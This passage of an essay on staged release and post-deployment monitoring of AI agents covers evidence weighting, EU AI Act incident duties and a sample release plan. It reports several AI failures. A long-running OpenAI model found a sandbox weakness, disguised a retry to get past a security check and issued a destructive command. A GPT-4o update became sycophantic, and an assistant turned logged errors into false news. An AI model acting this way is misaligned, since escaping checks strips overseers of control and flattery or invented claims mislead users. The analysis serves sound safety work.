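If a company's last four models each completed their service without a serious incident, the chance that the fifth will too is five in six. Even that figure assumes the new model is the same kind of product as the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

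Newer models can also be worse. In results that Petersson presented in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 at running the simulated vending business. His team first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He now believes the drop happened because Anthropic removed a part of training meant to develop business skills, but he hasn't tested this. A year of good results from Opus 4.7 would not have predicted the drop.

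A repair can weaken the evidence from earlier running time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to be confident in a fix. The same would apply to an agent whose developer rewrites its instructions after each incident.

Old evidence can be quite useful for predicting common chat behaviours. In OpenAI's tests, the previous model's rates predicted the next model's about as well overall as Deployment Simulation did. That may not hold for failures that take months to develop.

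One way to use old evidence without treating it as new is to give it a weight w between 0 and 1. If neither model has had a failure, the limit becomes

3 / (new user-years + w × old user-years)

Suppose the old model ran for 300 clean user-years and the new one has run for 50.

| Weight given to the old evidence | Highest failure rate not ruled out, per 100 user-years |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 6.0 |
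| 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (treat the models as identical) | 0.9 |

Nobody can measure w directly, so the developer should show the result for several values and use a different weight for each hazard. The weight might be near 1 for a failure in software that hasn't changed, and near 0 for a failure that depends on how the model handles persuasion. If the release is acceptable only with a weight near 1, the developer is relying mainly on the two models being alike and needs separate evidence that they are.

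## Gathering the evidence in use and stating what is untested

A developer can rarely collect 300 user-years, or watch one user for a year, before releasing a system outside the company. The usual compromise is staged release, in which the developer gives a few people access, monitors what happens, and lets in more people only if the results are good enough. Between stages, the developer must be able to pause or withdraw the system. Each stage adds real users, events and reactions while limiting how much harm a failure can do.

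### How OpenAI paused and repaired a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described its limited, monitored internal use of a model built to run alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. Before it made its public post about the NanoGPT speedrun, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access. In another case, a security check stopped it, and it disguised its next attempt to get past the check, stating this purpose openly in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable on its own even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

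OpenAI's evaluations had missed these failures, so it paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at remembering them.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
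- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is the company's own account, and it omits the number of users, running hours and replays. Replays don't always reproduce the original failure, so only those in which the model misbehaved again test the monitor.

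The severity ratings are open to question too. One "low-severity" incident was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it took effect. A reviewer who rated incidents by the harm they could have caused might have called it serious. OpenAI has also continued to adjust the safeguards to interrupt less. It says this hasn't weakened them, but the replays tested an earlier version.

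At least one of the failures, forgetting instructions, depends on the length of the run, so testers could have found it without real users by running the model for longer. In that case, OpenAI mainly learned from internal use what to test.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A small stage can also produce misleading results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

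Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests and tried the update on a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

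The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Each used it on at least one day a week, so the daily average was at least 71 million people, most of whom presumably got the new version. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users for those days, it would still have had at least 700,000 people a day to learn from, enough to detect the problem if OpenAI had been measuring it. The earlier trial failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

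In a post quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use changes over time. This fits the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which much of a warm model's early advantage faded. OpenAI has since promised to let its testers' concerns block a launch even when user trials look good, to add an opt-in trial phase, and to announce even subtle updates.

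The rollback brought back the old model, but it couldn't undo what people had done on the new one's advice.

### How long failures can stay hidden

A stage that ends before anyone notices a failure will look like a success. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes hidden failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, yet over eight weeks Wu documented 22 failures during which every automated indicator showed that all was well. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person noticed about 70% of them by reading the assistant's messages.

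In one case, a logging fault put error messages into the material for a nightly digest. The language model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and sent it to the user as news.

Wu then examined whether the assistant's audit system could have stopped the first 15 failures. It would not have fully prevented any of them, but would have given a partial warning of two. With the checks Wu added afterwards, it would at least partly block 13 of the 15 if they recurred. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system.

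The zero is less surprising given that Wu studied only failures that had got past the automated checks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up, tests prediction more fairly, using an automated observer that looks for every known failure pattern daily. The observer caught none of the four failures kept out of its design. With so few cases, it could still catch up to about half of new failures, but there is no sign yet that it does.

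Both papers concern the same assistant. In the first study, one operator classified the failures with help from Anthropic's Claude, and no independent person checked the results. The data also exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure has gone unnoticed may be more than 60 days.

The same basic problem has appeared outside this assistant. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which covers months of real use of a memory tool, reports that 580 offline tests missed the causes of two faults. The tests never connected to the live services whose delays were involved, so they could not have caught those causes.

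### Choosing the terms of each stage

Before a stage begins, the developer has to decide who gets access, for how long, what to measure, what will trigger a pause, and how to undo the agent's actions.

Giving access to more people, and more kinds of people, reveals more failures but puts more people at risk. Employees make a good first group because they know what they are testing and can easily report problems, but they may be poor stand-ins for customers. A small group may also miss tricks that a larger one finds, as happened with the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine.

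A stage should last long enough for its slowest important failure to develop and for someone to notice it. With silences like those in Wu's study, a four-week stage could end before anyone discovered what had gone wrong on the first day. But every extra month delays the benefits for people outside the trial, and the developer may want to replace the model before the stage is over.

Extra measurements catch more problems but also produce more false alarms. If a developer tracks 20 independent measures and each gives a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will do so in 64% of months, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Wu's most productive method was having a person read the output for half an hour a week. Reading other people's messages this way requires their permission.

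The developer also has to test the alarms. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran no code for months and reported success every time. Wu discovered this only after breaking something on purpose and finding that a check still passed.

When deciding when to pause, the developer has to balance missed problems against unnecessary interruptions. The table shows how often each of three rules would pause a stage of 300 user-years, assuming a constant risk and independent failures.

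| Pause after | If the true rate is 1 per 100 user-years | If it is 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first serious failure | 95% | 26% |
| The second | 80% | 4% |
| The third | 58% | 0.4% |

If a pause would be short and cause little disruption, one serious failure should trigger it. The developer can wait for more evidence before withdrawing the system permanently. It should set the rule in advance, because good results make it tempting to explain away a warning, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts.

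Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the rule. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that lawyers at a large aerospace company built for themselves. When someone asked who would be alerted if it stopped working correctly, nobody knew.

Undoing an agent's actions is harder than replacing a chatbot's model, because the agent leaves behind notes, orders and promises. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the work they surveyed, most of which focuses on storing and retrieving information. Restoring last week's memory file removes the faulty notes, but it also removes the record of a promise the agent made to a customer on Tuesday. The developer therefore needs a separate list of commitments that survives the restoration.

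Delays make actions easier to reverse. If a shop's agent holds its orders until the evening, the owner has time to cancel them, but the shop may lose scarce stock to faster buyers.

### What a small release can't show

Some reactions depend on how many people use the system, so they won't appear in a small stage, however long it lasts. Suppose a fraud takes $3,000 worth of work to invent and earns $50 from each shop that uses a certain agent. In a pilot with 20 shops, it would earn $1,000, so nobody has a reason to invent it. With 2,000 shops, it would earn $100,000.

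Tricks also spread more easily when more people can use them. Suppose each customer who learns a trick tells 20 others. If 1% of people shop somewhere that uses the agent, on average 0.2 of those 20 can try it, so the trick soon dies out. At 20%, four can, and each tells another 20.

A partial solution is to release the agent to every shop in one town instead of a few shops in every town. Customers there will then share tricks much as they would after a full release. But a town with only 15 shops still won't attract the fraudster, who needs more than 60 to make a profit. Competitors, journalists and regulators may also ignore a system until it is widespread. The developer should therefore make the final increase gradual and keep monitoring after the last stage.

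### The case against learning from users

OpenAI defends releasing in steps by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The failures that tests missed in its own case and in Wu's case support this argument. But incomplete tests can also be a reason to wait longer or to give the agent fewer powers.

A common objection is that this approach turns users into test subjects, which applies much more strongly to the GPT-4o update than to the long-running model. OpenAI's own staff used the long-running model while the company was testing it, but ChatGPT's users had no warning of the update because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. Asking users for consent would help, but it wouldn't protect outsiders such as the people running the NanoGPT benchmark, who hadn't agreed to take part in a trial of OpenAI's model.

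Another objection concerns harm that nobody can reverse. For harm that builds up steadily, the total before a system stops is roughly

users × harm per user per day × (days to notice + days to undo)

A smaller rollout stage exposes fewer users to a failure, and better monitoring reduces the number of days they are exposed. Neither helps much if the first failure does all the damage, for instance by publishing a company's private records.

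Sometimes a release is irreversible. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that a company can't roll back an open-source model this way, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it.

Staged release is therefore easiest to defend for failures that are fairly common and recoverable, among people who have agreed to take part. It is a poor way to learn about rare disasters, because most small stages would pass without one. For those risks, the developer has to limit what the agent can do, as the bank's payment limit does for the homeware shop.

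### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some monitoring compulsory. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

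The main high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

It is less clear whether the monitoring duty itself applies yet. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert treats the duty as applicable to some products since 2 August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with the postponed rules, so the duty probably has little practical effect before they apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

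The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone dies, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so if a failure stays hidden for 60 days, the authorities might not hear of it until day 75.

Article 73 also affects rollbacks, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It would be wise to save the faulty version, its memory and its logs before restoring an older version.

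Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (*Article 55*), separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, though it is reviewing the threshold. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

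Companies can choose to follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that an incident report under the Code includes related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

These duties are unlikely to cover the developer of the homeware shop's agent, because the agent only orders stock, sets prices and answers customers. The developer therefore has to set its own rules.

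### A release plan for the shop agent

Suppose the developer hopes to sell the agent to 2,000 homeware shops. The developer has already tested the agent against the hazards it could build in advance, and now needs evidence on owners, suppliers, customers and fraud. It defines a serious failure as a loss of more than $1,000 that the shop can't recover.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
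| Shops | 10 | 60, including the first 10 | 300, including the first 60 |
| Length | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Exposure | 2.5 shop-years | 30 shop-years | 300 shop-years |
| What the agent can do without approval | Nothing | Orders up to $100 and refunds up to $30 | Payments up to $500 |
| Highest rate of serious failure not ruled out by a clean record | 120 per 100 shop-years | 10 per 100 | 1 per 100 |
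| Pause every shop if | The agent acts without approval | There is one serious failure, or the agent tries to get round a limit | There is one serious failure, or the agent tries to get round a limit |
| Don't expand if | Owners correct more than 5% of its proposals in the last month | Owners catch fewer than 80% of planted mistakes | Suppliers' quotes or total refunds rise clearly faster than in similar shops without the agent |

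Stage 1 is too small to show that the agent is safe, but it should reveal frequent faults while an owner checks every action. In stage 2, the developer plants two harmless mistakes per shop each month. Each month's 120 results give the share of mistakes that owners catch to within about 7 percentage points, so the developer should combine several months of results before acting on a small drop.

Stage 3 lasts a year so that it includes Christmas and gives suppliers time to learn how the agent negotiates. Two towns take part in full so that customers can share tricks. A second serious failure with the same cause ends the stage, because it would mean the repair hadn't worked.

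The plan takes 21 months, and the developer may well replace the model during that time. The developer should try each new model for a month in the ten longest-running shops, where the owners' habits are most established. Those owners may no longer read closely, so the developer's staff should also check every action that month.

### The residual-risk statement

Residual risk is whatever the evidence leaves untested, and the developer should write it down before the full release. Levy and Berger's prototype for checking workplace agents separates confirmed findings, reproducible risks and unknowns, so that it doesn't report a setting as verified when nobody could inspect it. They tried the prototype on only six scenarios, which they had written themselves, but its categories work well for recording residual risk.

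Suppose stage 3 ends after one serious failure. The statement might read as follows, with the evidence for each part beside it.

| | Statement | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This covers version 4 of the agent, with payments up to $500, in 300 homeware shops over 12 months. It expires in a year, or earlier if the model, its instructions or the payment limit changes. | The version history and the bank's settings |
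| Confirmed | One shop lost $1,440 on three false invoices of $480 each. If shops fail independently and the risk is constant, the rate of serious failure is below 1.6 per 100 shop-years with 95% confidence. In 2,000 shops, that could still mean 32 such losses a year. | The shops' accounts and the calculation |
| Repaired | We paused every shop and added a check on new suppliers. Only 110 of the 300 shop-years came after this change. | The dates of the pause and the change |
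| Reproducible risk | Owners caught 91% of planted mistakes in their first month and 82% in their twelfth. | The list of planted mistakes and each owner's response |
| Unknown | No shop has used the agent for more than 21 months, and only ten have used it for more than 18. We don't know how suppliers or fraudsters will respond when 2,000 shops use it. | Each shop's start date |
| Response | The head of operations can pause every shop within an hour and will do so after any loss above $1,000. | The record of the last practice pause |

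Each false invoice was just below the $500 limit, so a reviewer should ask whether a daily limit would be safer. A reviewer should also question the figure of 1.6, because copies of one agent can all fall for the same fraud. The statement gives enough detail to raise both points.

A poor statement usually has one or more of these faults:

- It gives the number of users but not how long each of them used the system.
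- It reports "no serious incidents" without defining "serious" or explaining how anyone looked for them. OpenAI's public account of its long-running model would have this fault if someone used it as a risk statement.
- It rates near misses by the damage they did, so a destructive command that happened to time out counts as minor.
- Its evidence comes from an earlier model, or from safeguards that the developer has since relaxed.
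- Every risk it lists already has a test result. In most of the failures that Wu audited, nobody had thought of the problem beforehand, so a list with no unknowns is probably incomplete.
- It calls an untested risk "low" without giving a reason.
- It has no expiry date, and it doesn't say who can stop the system or what would make them do it.
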